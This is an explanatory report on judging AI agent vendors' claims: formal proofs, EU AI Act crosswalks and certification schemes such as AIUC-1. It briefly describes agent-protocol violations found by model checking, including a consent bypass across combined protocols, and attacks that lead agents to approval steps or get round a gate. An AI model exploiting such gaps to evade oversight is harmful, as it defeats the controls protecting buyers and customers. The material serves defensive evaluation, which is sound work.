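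seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example of what a buyer should expect from a vendor. It lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof takes on trust. It also assumes that the hardware works and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels, in which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. The project considers these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof checker. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, suggests judging any claim of verification by how strong the property is and how far the model is from the real system. ACP's result is weaker than seL4's on both counts, since it covers selected properties of a simplified design.

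Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how well such assumptions hold. They reviewed and attacked three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
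|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not guarantee that a request would take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Unproved code connecting the system to its surroundings | 11 | Verdi crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because the researchers looked specifically for them during more than eight months of work, and mature systems without proofs have many. Proof seems to have worked well for the parts it covered. The bugs were concentrated in the specifications, the tools and a few hundred lines of connecting code. For instance, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. The sample was small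 and the systems were prototypes, so the proportions may not apply to commercial agents. But agents have a lot of connecting code, since each tool needs some. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing kit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, which suggests a buyer can find many such faults without redoing any proofs.

Wi-Fi had a similar problem on a much larger scale. WPA2, the security protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks, sets up an encryption key through an exchange of four messages. Researchers proved in 2005 that this exchange kept the key secret and confirmed the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that makes a device accept the third message twice. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, which lets an attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The proofs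 remained correct because KRACK never reveals the key, but they did not cover when a device should install it. Manufacturers had to patch a huge number of products.

Other errors were in the designs. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) reports that researchers found a safety bug in EPaxos, a protocol for coordinating servers, several years after it was published with a TLA+ specification and a handwritten proof. A published specification does not show that anyone searched it thoroughly for errors, and no program has checked each step of a handwritten proof. Programmers can also make mistakes when they implement a sound specification. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in raft implementations* describes faults in implementations of Raft, another such protocol, whose TLA+ specification covers only the core. Antithesis, which sells software testing, still recommends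 starting from a formal specification and expects far more bugs without one.

### From a broken model to a test of real software

A counterexample can be more useful to a buyer than a clean result, because someone can try it on the actual product. Zheng and Zhang built a tool, AgentConform, that does this for agent protocols. It works in several steps:

1. The researchers extract the statements in a protocol's documents that affect its behaviour, and record whether each one is mandatory, recommended or optional. For the Model Context Protocol (MCP), they extracted 37 statements from eight documents.
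2. They turn the statements into a structured description that separates what the protocol does from ordinary events, such as an expired password, and from an attacker's actions.
3. The tool converts this description into a TLA+ model. TLC checks it against each of 11 security principles separately, so that one violation does not hide another.
4. When TLC finds a violation, the tool saves the sequence of steps. An adapter translates each step into a call to real software, and the tool checks whether the same violation occurs there.

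TLC found 33 violations across the models of five protocols. The researchers ran 42 tests on official software kits and reference servers, and report that the tests confirmed violations in real implementations. They are withholding most details until the developers have had time to respond, so readers cannot yet tell how many of the 33 were confirmed.

The researchers also separate failures to follow a protocol's specification from gaps in the specification itself. MCP's specification says that servers must sanitise the output of tools, but the official software kit did not do so, which is a failure of the first kind. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, sets no limits on how an agent may pass its permissions to another, which violates one of the researchers' own principles but not A2A's rules. Another category covers violations caused by a mistake in the formal model. A buyer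 who sees a count of violations should ask how many fall into each group.

Protocols did worse in combination. The researchers modelled five arrangements in which two protocols, or two systems using the same one, share a connecting component, and TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 properties they checked. In one pattern, a request that requires user consent under the first protocol goes through the second, which does not require it. These results are preliminary and depend on how the researchers modelled the connection. The models were also small, with two or three agents, which limits what anyone can conclude from the properties that held but does not undermine the violations TLC found.

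### Checks an outside expert can run in a few days

Constructing a proof can take months or years, but checking the main claims about an existing one is often much quicker. For a protocol like ACP, an expert could do the following:

1. Rerun the search. The vendor should supply the model, its configuration file and the version of the checker. ACP's single-agent run should finish within an hour on similar hardware, report 3,147,864 distinct states and leave none waiting. If states are still waiting, the search is incomplete.
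2. Translate each property into plain English, and mark those that follow directly from a definition. The buyer can then compare the rest with its own main worry. If that is duplicate refunds and no property mentions them, the proof does not help.
3. List the assumptions and find evidence for each one in the buyer's own installation. For ACP this includes the database setting for simultaneous requests, and who can delete or change the log.
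4. Plant a fault in a copy of the model. If the expert cut the base score for a payment from 35 to 5, the invariants in ACP's basic model would all still hold, although the gate would now approve payments from sensitive accounts. The extended model should report a violation, because one of its invariants forbids exactly that. A checker that accepts every planted fault is not testing much.
5. Compare the model with the product. The expert should confirm which version of the rules the product uses, run the published test cases against it, and try sequences of steps from the model, including simultaneous requests and duplicate messages.
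6. Look for ways around the gate. The expert lists every tool, password and network connection the agent can use, then switches off the gate in a test environment and asks for a refund. ACP requires a system to deny the action if a component fails, so a refund that still goes through means either that the product breaks this rule or that the agent has another route to the money.

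## What a claim to cover a law establishes

A vendor whose product passes these checks may also advertise that it "covers" the EU AI Act. Vendors usually support this claim with a crosswalk, a table that matches a standard's requirements or a product's features to the clauses of a law. Even if every row is accurate, the buyer may not know whether the product meets the law, because two texts can "match" just by addressing the same topic.

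### How a crosswalk is made

To claim that a standard covers a law, its author splits the law into items, shortens the wording of each, looks for a matching control in the standard, and labels how well it fits. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) shows more of this work than many authors would. He lists 31 items from the Act and finds that his own AI Adoption Controls Framework meets 17 directly, meets 13 partly, and deliberately omits one. He also discloses that he drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day.

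Each step involves choices. The total of 17 depends partly on where Saxton divided the text, since human oversight could be treated as one item or as five. Rewriting can also change the meaning. Saxton summarises Article 4 as a duty to ensure that staff are sufficiently AI literate. That was roughly the original duty, but since July 2026 Article 4 has required only measures that support AI literacy, and it explicitly does not require anyone to guarantee a particular level. A company that followed Saxton's summary would therefore do more than the law requires. A summary that understated a duty would be more serious, because a company could follow it and still break the law, and the table would look just as complete.

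A crosswalk may also list articles that don't apply to the buyer's system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by what they do. A customer service agent that processes refunds mainly has to follow the Act's transparency rules and data protection law. It becomes high-risk if a company uses it in certain credit or insurance decisions. An agent that ranks job applicants is already high-risk. The articles on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, so a vendor could map its refund agent to them perfectly without covering any of the agent's legal duties.

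### Four levels of match

Suppose the retailer also wants an agent to rank job applicants, and a vendor says that its product matches Article 12 of the Act, on logging. The claim could mean any of four things:

- Same subject: the product's documents and the article are both about logs. Logs kept only for billing would qualify.
- Same requirement: a product that does what its documents describe would also do what the article demands, for the same system and to the same extent.
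- Evidence that the requirement is met: someone has examined the version the retailer will use and has results showing that it records the right events.
- Legal effect: the law itself attaches a consequence to the match, for example that an authority must presume the system complies.

A crosswalk can show that two texts share a subject and, if its author read both carefully, a requirement. Showing that a system meets the requirement takes evidence from the system itself, and whether meeting the standard has any legal effect depends on the law.

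### Two mappings and the text of the Act

MolTrust, a protocol from a Zurich company, gives agents verifiable identities and signed limits on what they may do. In April 2026 its author compared it with the Act article by article. The comparison, *EU AI Act Mapping* (Kroehl, 2026), rates the protocol "live" on logging and human oversight, meaning that the relevant features are already running and can be inspected.

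Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must include events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. MolTrust creates a signed record of an agent's interaction with another party and puts a hash of that record on a public blockchain within 60 seconds.

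MolTrust's records and Article 12 both concern logging, but the records meet only part of the article's requirement. For example, an agent that ranks applicants might start scoring women lower after its provider replaces the underlying model. A log that serves the article's purposes would need to show that replacement. MolTrust's records cover interactions, and Kroehl does not explain how they would capture a change inside the agent. He stresses that nobody can alter a record without detection. That would help an investigator, but Article 12 does not require it. The blockchain holds only a hash of the record, so someone still has to store the record itself for at least the six months that other articles require.

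As evidence for both logging and human oversight, Kroehl names a section of the specification and a live service that an outsider can try. These can show that the feature exists in MolTrust's own system, but the retailer would need a further test on the vendor's agent, for example replacing the model and checking whether the log records the change.

The second mapping belongs to the Agent Governance Protocol (AGP), which is hosted on the website of BIAN, a banking industry association. AGP controls an agent's access to its tools. A developer first registers a task with a risk tier and an accountable owner. The agent then records its decision and reasons, and a policy check allows the action, refuses it, quarantines it or sends it to a person for approval. AGP's *Introduction* describes the result as "EU AI Act ready" and as "compliance evidence, out of the box" for four articles, including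 12 and 14.

AGP's ledger records the intent, decision, policy verdict, approval and execution for each governed action. It therefore logs more of the agent's reasoning than MolTrust's interaction records do, but it misses anything the agent does without going through the gate.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It lists five things that those people must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

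| What overseers must be able to do | What MolTrust offers | What AGP offers |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | A list of permitted actions, a trust score and records of violations | Reasons and an uncertainty score for each decision |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Interpret the output correctly | Nothing for the model's output, which Kroehl leaves to the model's provider | The same reasons and score |
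| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | A human signature for transactions above a financial limit | Human approval before high-risk actions |
| Stop the system safely | Withdrawal of the agent's credentials, which takes effect within 60 seconds | Withdrawal of a permission, which stops all pending actions under it |

Both protocols share the article's subject and meet part of its requirement. MolTrust's main control suits the retailer poorly, because an agent that wrongly rejects an applicant spends no money and so crosses no financial limit. It is also unclear what happens at the limit. Kroehl describes it as enforced, but the consequence he gives for crossing it without a signature is a permanent record of the violation. That record may come too late if the action cannot be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Smith's summary of the paper he wrote with Nannini, concludes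 that review after the fact is insufficient for irreversible actions if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

AGP's approval clearly comes before the action, but whether a person has to give it depends on the risk tier that someone declared at the start. Low- and medium-risk actions go ahead without a person's approval. If the developer put the ranking of applicants in the medium tier, the agent could reject all of them unsupervised.

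Even a compulsory approval may not amount to oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that a group of agents can produce more requests than people can properly review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve them without scrutiny. It adds that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. The paper reports no experiments to support these arguments, but the Act also includes over-reliance on its list. A record of a manager clicking "approve" 400 times in an afternoon would satisfy AGP's mapping, but an inspector might treat it as evidence of a breach.

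### Stated gaps and unstated ones

Kroehl writes that his mapping is neither a conformity assessment nor a statement of legal compliance. He lists duties that MolTrust does not address, including assessing effects on fundamental rights, reporting serious incidents to authorities, and training staff. He also marks training data quality as a gap, which may be the most important one for a recruitment agent. The retailer learns from the mapping that it must ask someone else about the training data.

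AGP's introduction has no such list and no disclaimer. It matches Article 9 to the risk label on each task, but the two have only their subject in common. Article 9 requires a continuous process for finding, assessing and reducing risks over the system's whole life. The ledger may well be useful evidence in an assessment, but calling it compliance evidence suggests that somebody has already compared it with everything the article requires.

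Kroehl is candid, but some of his ratings are wrong. Under his method, organisational processes count as gaps, yet he rates Article 9 "live" while leaving the risk management process to the user. For Article 15, on accuracy, he cites signed records that stop an agent from later denying what it said, but these don't show how often the agent is right. He also assigns the conformity assessment to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, although the Act requires the provider to do it. A retailer that accepted this could end up doing work that is its vendor's responsibility.

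Judged as a document, Kroehl's mapping is the more useful of the two to a buyer overall, because the buyer can see from its gaps what to ask for next. AGP's design appears closer to what Article 14 requires on human approval, though.

### How a match acquires legal effect

Under Article 40, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the law's requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only to the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still overturn it, for example by showing that the recruitment agent's logs miss dangerous failures even though the vendor followed the standard.

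The Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. Under Article 41, following these specifications has the same effect as following harmonised standards. Standards remain voluntary, so a provider can show compliance in another way, but it then has to make the whole case itself.

The European Commission says each cited standard will have an annex matching the Act's legal requirements to the standard's clauses. The annex looks much like a vendor's table, but its authority comes from the Commission's request for the standard, its review and the citation.

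A provider must also put its system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The route depends on the use:

| System | Route | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | Internal control under Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | Annex VI if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications, otherwise Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
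| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Often a notified body |

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE marking. The CE marking on a recruitment agent would therefore rest on the provider's own assessment, which may surprise a buyer who takes the marking for official approval.

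Under Annex VII, a notified body (a certifier designated by a member state) examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can run its own tests, and it issues a certificate. Periodic audits follow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a list of codes for the kinds of AI that each body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". A buyer can check whether a notified body holds the relevant code, though the list has a separate code for generative AI and does not define an agent.

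A certificate from a private scheme such as AIUC-1 is not part of any of these routes. A provider could include the test results in its technical documentation as evidence, but it would still have to show which requirement each result supports.

### Where the European standards stand

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act. The first to be cited in the Official Journal is EN 18286, on quality management, which was called prEN 18286 in draft. Its public enquiry ended in January 2026. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's approval in June and expected the citation later in the year. Digital Policy Alert records formal adoption on 12 July and legal effect from 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

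The citation changed what a vendor could claim, but BSI was already describing the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" in July, about three months earlier.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists the subjects the Commission asked for, including design control, procedures for testing before, during and after development, and a strategy for handling later changes to a system. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard applies in any sector and belongs to a suite of related standards. A provider could follow it closely and still sell a recruitment agent with inadequate logs. Smith advises treating the standards in the suite as interdependent and regards conformity with one alone as insufficient.

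Article 40 of the Act grants the presumption of conformity for requirements on the system itself, such as logging and oversight, but the duty to have a quality management system appears in another section. The Digital Omnibus refers to a presumption for both sections, which suggests that legislators intended one for quality management too. A vendor that relies on EN 18286 should still be able to show the annex and the terms of the citation.

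Most of the remaining standards were unfinished in late 2026:

- Logging: in January the draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues. The version in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), dated July, has the title "Logging" alone. A crosswalk written against the January draft may therefore cite the wrong document for Article 14.
- Cybersecurity: iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that this draft went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the listed due date, with publication expected in January 2027.
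- Risk management, accuracy, datasets and bias: these drafts had not reached public enquiry when Nannini and colleagues described them early in the year. CEN and CENELEC had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

Until the Commission cites these standards, a claim to follow one of them has no legal effect, however good the draft is. Outsiders also struggle to follow the work because early drafts are confidential. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more openness.

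Agents add to the uncertainty because neither the Act nor the draft standards used "agent" as a legal category when Nannini and colleagues wrote. Anyone who maps an agent protocol to the Act therefore has to interpret the Act. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. Regulators don't have to accept this reading, but it fits Article 12, under which logs are meant to help reveal substantial changes.

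### Which dates apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The legislators said the reason was that standards, common specifications and national authorities were late. Papers by Kroehl and by Kaptein and colleagues give the old date, which was correct when they wrote in the spring. A vendor that still cited the old date in December to hurry a buyer would be wrong.

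Although the new dates delay some duties, since 2 August 2026 the provider of a refund agent has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

If a vendor first puts its recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties generally apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A retailer that buys an agent in November 2027 could receive one that lawfully lacks the logs Article 12 describes. If it wants those logs, it would need to require them in the contract.

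### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it as a harmonised standard for the Act. International agreement on the standard and an accredited certificate do not replace that citation, and neither would adopting the same text as a European standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives and gives it considerable freedom over scope and controls. The EU AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider cannot accept a risk to applicants because the product is profitable. EN 18286 was written because the Act needed a quality management standard based on the provider's legal duties.

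Vendor A's certificate could still make compliance easier. A certified company probably already has people responsible for AI risks, a way to control documents and a schedule of internal audits, all of which it can reuse for EN 18286. The retailer should ask for a list of what the vendor had to add. If the vendor says it added nothing, it has probably compared only the standards' headings.

### When a crosswalk saves work

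Companies still have a good reason to want crosswalks. Smith counts at least nine EU laws that a provider of agents must plan for, and many customers also want a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. Without a crosswalk, a company might test the same access controls three times and give the results to three teams.

EU law permits some of this reuse. Certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and many have already assessed the effects on data protection. The Digital Omnibus lets them refer to or copy the parts of the earlier assessment that already meet a requirement of the fundamental rights assessment. The deployer of a recruitment agent could reuse its description of the applicants' data, but might still have to write about discrimination. The same law treats a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain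 conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This match has legal effect because legislators wrote it into the Act.

A private crosswalk saves work if it leads a team to evidence that satisfies both requirements. The evidence has to concern the same system and version, cover a long enough period and meet the stricter of the two requirements. For example, a test showing that only three people can change the recruitment agent's settings may be used in both a SOC 2 report and part of an AI Act file. A sample of logs from the company's payroll software would not be evidence about that agent for either document.

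The crosswalk also has to be current and specific. A useful row lists the exact paragraph of the law, the product version, the evidence and what remains to be done. The retailer could compare the row for Article 14 with the article itself, then ask the vendor to show a manager stopping the agent halfway through a list of applicants.

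## Who checks the certifier

Vendor A's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is worth little if the company that issued it did a poor audit. The retailer did not observe the audit, so it depends on whoever supervises the auditor. An accreditation body usually supervises auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, a state licensing board and the accountancy profession supervise them for SOC 2, and AIUC supervises them for AIUC-1.

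### The accreditation chain

Suppose Sensiba certified vendor A. ANAB accredited Sensiba for ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2025 and supervises this part of its work. An accreditation body reads a sample of the certifier's files, interviews its staff and sends assessors to watch its auditors during real audits. If the work is poor, the accreditation body can demand corrections, or suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

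Accreditation bodies in other countries check ANAB. They examine whether it follows ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and watch it assess a certifier. Bodies that pass sign an arrangement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, which lets a British buyer rely on a certificate issued under an American accreditation.

ILAC used to run these arrangements for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran them for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the work of both on 1 January 2026, as ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains. ILAC describes the new organisation as a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. Its first members included 156 accreditation bodies, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. SAC, Singapore's accreditation body, says the old ILAC and IAF marks stay valid until the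 new mark is fully in use, so an IAF mark on a recent certificate is no reason for suspicion.

The chain of oversight ends with Global ACI, whose members review one another. They have a reason to be strict because they all benefit if buyers trust accreditation, but a member may hesitate to criticise a body that could review it in a few years.

Accreditation is usually voluntary. An unaccredited certifier can still sell certificates against ISO/IEC 42001, and the only visible difference may be a missing accreditation mark. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, but several compete in the United States, so the buyer of an American certificate should also check that the accreditation body has signed the international arrangement.

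### What the standards demand

An accreditation body judges each certifier or laboratory against a standard for its type of work.

The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of management systems. It requires a first audit in two stages, in which auditors check whether the client's documents and plans are ready, then whether people follow them in practice. Someone who took no part in the audit must decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts up to three years, with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year before the renewal year. The certifier may not give its clients consultancy on their management systems, and it must wait at least two years after carrying out a client's internal audits before certifying that client. It must also stop clients from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product is certified. If vendor A prints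 its ISO/IEC 42001 mark on the refund agent's product page, the retailer could complain to the certifier.

ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of products, processes and services. The certifier evaluates the product itself, and someone who did not take part in the evaluation decides whether to certify it. The certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or advise its clients on doing so. Testing must meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025.

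ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, that its staff can carry them out, and that it monitors whether its results are valid, for example by comparing them with other laboratories' results. If the laboratory reports a pass or fail, it must record the rule it used, including how it allowed for measurement uncertainty. A manufacturer's own laboratory can be accredited, so accreditation doesn't make a test independent of the vendor.

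ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The certifier must use auditors who understand AI technology and its risks, and allow enough time for the audit given the client's size and its use of AI. The standard came out in July 2025, but Sensiba reports that ANAB had been accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 since September 2024. A buyer can therefore ask whether the accreditation body has since assessed the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

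### The accountants' parallel system

SOC 2 reports come from a separate system that has no accreditation body. In the United States, a firm needs a licence from a state board of accountancy to issue one, and the board can suspend or revoke that licence. The firm must follow the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern how an accountant gathers evidence and words a conclusion.

The firm must also be independent and appear so to a reasonable outsider. The partner in charge cannot own shares in the client, and the firm's fee cannot depend on the conclusion. The firm also cannot make management's decisions and then report on the results. It may do some other work for the client if management supervises that work and takes responsibility for it. This rule on consultancy is looser than the one in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

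About every three years, an accountancy firm has a sample of its work reviewed by another firm, which grades it pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. If the firm issues SOC 2 reports, the sample must include at least one. The firm generally chooses and pays its reviewer, which is an obvious weakness. CertPro, which sells compliance services, reports that the AICPA planned closer oversight of peer reviews involving SOC 2 from June 2026. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, accountants complain that the marketing of compliance software puts pressure on firms to cut corners, which is a reason for closer oversight.

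AICPA & CIMA's *Journal of Accountancy Podcast* stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The report contains the accountant's opinion, the tests and any exceptions found, so a vendor can truthfully say it "has a SOC 2 report" even if the opinion is unfavourable.

A licence shows that someone can be held to professional rules, but it is weaker evidence of skill with AI. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants have the credibility and skills to evaluate AI systems, but the magazine belongs to the profession that would get the work. A buyer can test the claim by asking who on the assurance team has attacked or built an AI agent.

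### How AIUC-1 works as a scheme

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. It has more than 50 controls across six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Sensiba says AIUC developed the standard with the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies also helps shape it. When KPMG received its certificate, it announced that it would join the consortium, so some of the companies that influence the requirements also have to meet them. This is common in standards work, and companies that use a standard know where its requirements fail. ANSI requires voting rules and interest categories to keep such members from dominating.

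AIUC also authorises the auditors. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor, and Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and Sensiba followed. A new auditor has provisional status while AIUC observes one of its audits (a witness audit), and gains full status if the audit meets AIUC's standards. Sensiba (2026) announced that it had completed this process on 4 November. Accreditation bodies also use witness audits, so the method is sound, but unlike those bodies, AIUC has no outside body checking how strictly it applies the method.

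Certification usually takes four to eight weeks after the vendor and the assessors have agreed which agent to cover. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the steps. Sigman works for Schellman, so the account comes from inside the scheme:

1. AIUC's team collects the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and looks for gaps.
2. The same team works with the vendor to close the gaps, which can include new policies and technical changes.
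3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic scenarios, to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or misuses its tools.
4. The outside auditor evaluates the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms to the standard.

AIUC then issues the certificate. It lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent is tested at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company whose customer service agent is certified. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so its text can change several times before a certificate expires.

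ISO/IEC 17065 would probably prohibit the second step, because the team that helps to fix the agent belongs to the company that then tests it and issues the certificate. Testers may be reluctant to find that their colleagues' advice failed. They may also design tests for the weaknesses the gap assessment identified and miss others. The final audit offers some protection, and Sensiba says auditors must review production code, settings and logs. But an auditor who thought the tests were too easy would have to tell the company that authorises it to do these audits.

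The three systems divide the work as follows:

| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the requirements | ISO and IEC's joint committee | AICPA | AIUC, with its consortium |
| Authorise the assessor | An accreditation body, if the certifier seeks accreditation | State board of accountancy | AIUC |
| Examine the controls | Certifier | Accountancy firm | Auditor authorised by AIUC |
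| Attack the agent | Not required | Not required | AIUC |
| Issue the result | Certifier | Accountancy firm | AIUC |
| Check whoever authorises the assessor | Other accreditation bodies, through Global ACI | State government | No external accreditation body |

Sensiba works in all three columns, so a buyer can learn little about supervision from its name on a document without knowing what kind of document it is.

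### What the AICPA and AIUC offering adds

The joint offering of October 2026 would combine the second and third columns. AIUC-1 includes an attack on the agent, which a SOC 2 examination normally doesn't. A buyer of the combined assessment could learn whether the vendor controls who can change the refund agent and whether the agent resists hidden instructions.

The larger gain could be in supervision. If a licensed accountant signs a conclusion about the agent, a state board can discipline the accountant and a peer reviewer can examine the file, but neither has that power over AIUC. The attestation standards also require an accountant who relies on an outside specialist to evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity. An accountant who used AIUC's tests as evidence for an opinion would therefore have to consider AIUC's commercial interests and record the result.

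Whether buyers get this benefit depends on what the accountant's opinion covers. It might cover everything, including the tests, or only the SOC 2 part, with AIUC's certificate attached. The second arrangement would not change how AIUC-1 is supervised, although the AICPA's name would appear beside it. Journal of Accountancy calls the offering an "assurance certification", a phrase that combines two kinds of document the AICPA otherwise keeps separate. During the pilot, a buyer should ask a vendor who signed each page and under which standard.

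Two changes to the accountants' rules also affect the offering. The AICPA is taking comments on revised SOC 2 criteria until mid-January, shortly before the planned full launch in early 2027. The first combined reports may therefore use different criteria from later ones. From 15 December, the independence rules will also use a new definition of "attest engagement team". If AIUC's testers contribute to an accountant's examination, someone will have to decide whether those rules apply to them.

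### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, authorises auditors, tests agents, issues certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important issue with the scheme. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC owns the standard, so it benefits if many vendors can pass. It could favour auditors who rarely cause trouble for its customers, and it might lose both a certificate and an insurance sale if an agent fails its test. These are incentives, and neither Zeltser nor Korman, as Zeltser cites him, offers evidence that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed.

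AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives it the opposite incentive, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The argument has some force, since an ordinary certifier seldom pays for a client's later accident, while an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to.

AIUC's incentive to reject a weak agent depends on how much of the loss it bears. In an invented example, a weak agent has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million insured loss in a year, so the expected loss is $100,000. AIUC would receive $60,000 for certifying and insuring the agent. If AIUC bore the whole loss, it would expect to lose $40,000 and should turn the agent away. If other insurers carried 80% of the loss, AIUC's share of the expected loss would be $20,000, and it would expect to gain $40,000 by accepting the agent. If the vendor bought only the certificate, AIUC's expected insurance loss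 would be zero.

The policy also has to cover the harm that worries the buyer. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds to thousands of customers may never cause a claim, because each customer loses too little to sue. Insurance gives AIUC a good reason to find out how dangerous an agent is, but a weaker reason to tell the retailer, because an insurer can protect itself without refusing a certificate. It can charge a risky vendor more, set a low coverage limit or exclude the most likely type of loss, and the public certificate will look the same as everyone else's.

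A retailer could therefore ask whether the vendor bought a policy, what share of its losses AIUC would pay, and whether the policy excludes anything the certificate covers. The answers would be more informative than the general argument about incentives.

There is also a case for combining the roles. A company that sees both test results and insurance claims can learn which failures cost money and add them to the next quarter's tests. Separate organisations might take years to share that information, if they shared it at all. ISO/IEC 42001 separates the roles much more cleanly, but its certifiers don't have to test the agent by attacking it.

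AIUC could keep most of this advantage and still accept outside supervision. GLOBALG.A.P., a private scheme for farms, owns its standard but requires its certifiers to hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065. Under a similar arrangement, AIUC would let an accredited certifier decide on each AIUC-1 certificate and move its work helping companies close gaps to a separate company. An accredited laboratory could run the tests. AIUC would still profit from the standard's popularity, so buyers would still need to know who votes on the requirements.

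### How to verify a certificate

A buyer can do most of the following checks in an afternoon. The example is vendor A's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with important differences for the other two documents noted.

1. Get the document. A badge on a website has no scope or expiry date. Ask for the certificate, and note its number, the exact legal name of the company and the sites. For SOC 2, ask for the full report, which vendors usually share under a confidentiality agreement.
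2. Find the registry entry. Search the certifier's own register, or the international database that IAF launched as CertSearch. A missing entry may only mean that the records are incomplete, so ask the certifier directly, using contact details from its own website instead of those on the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 obliges a certifier to confirm on request whether a certificate is valid. For AIUC-1, ask AIUC. SOC 2 has no central public register of reports, so confirm with the accountancy firm that it issued this one, and look up its licence with the state board.
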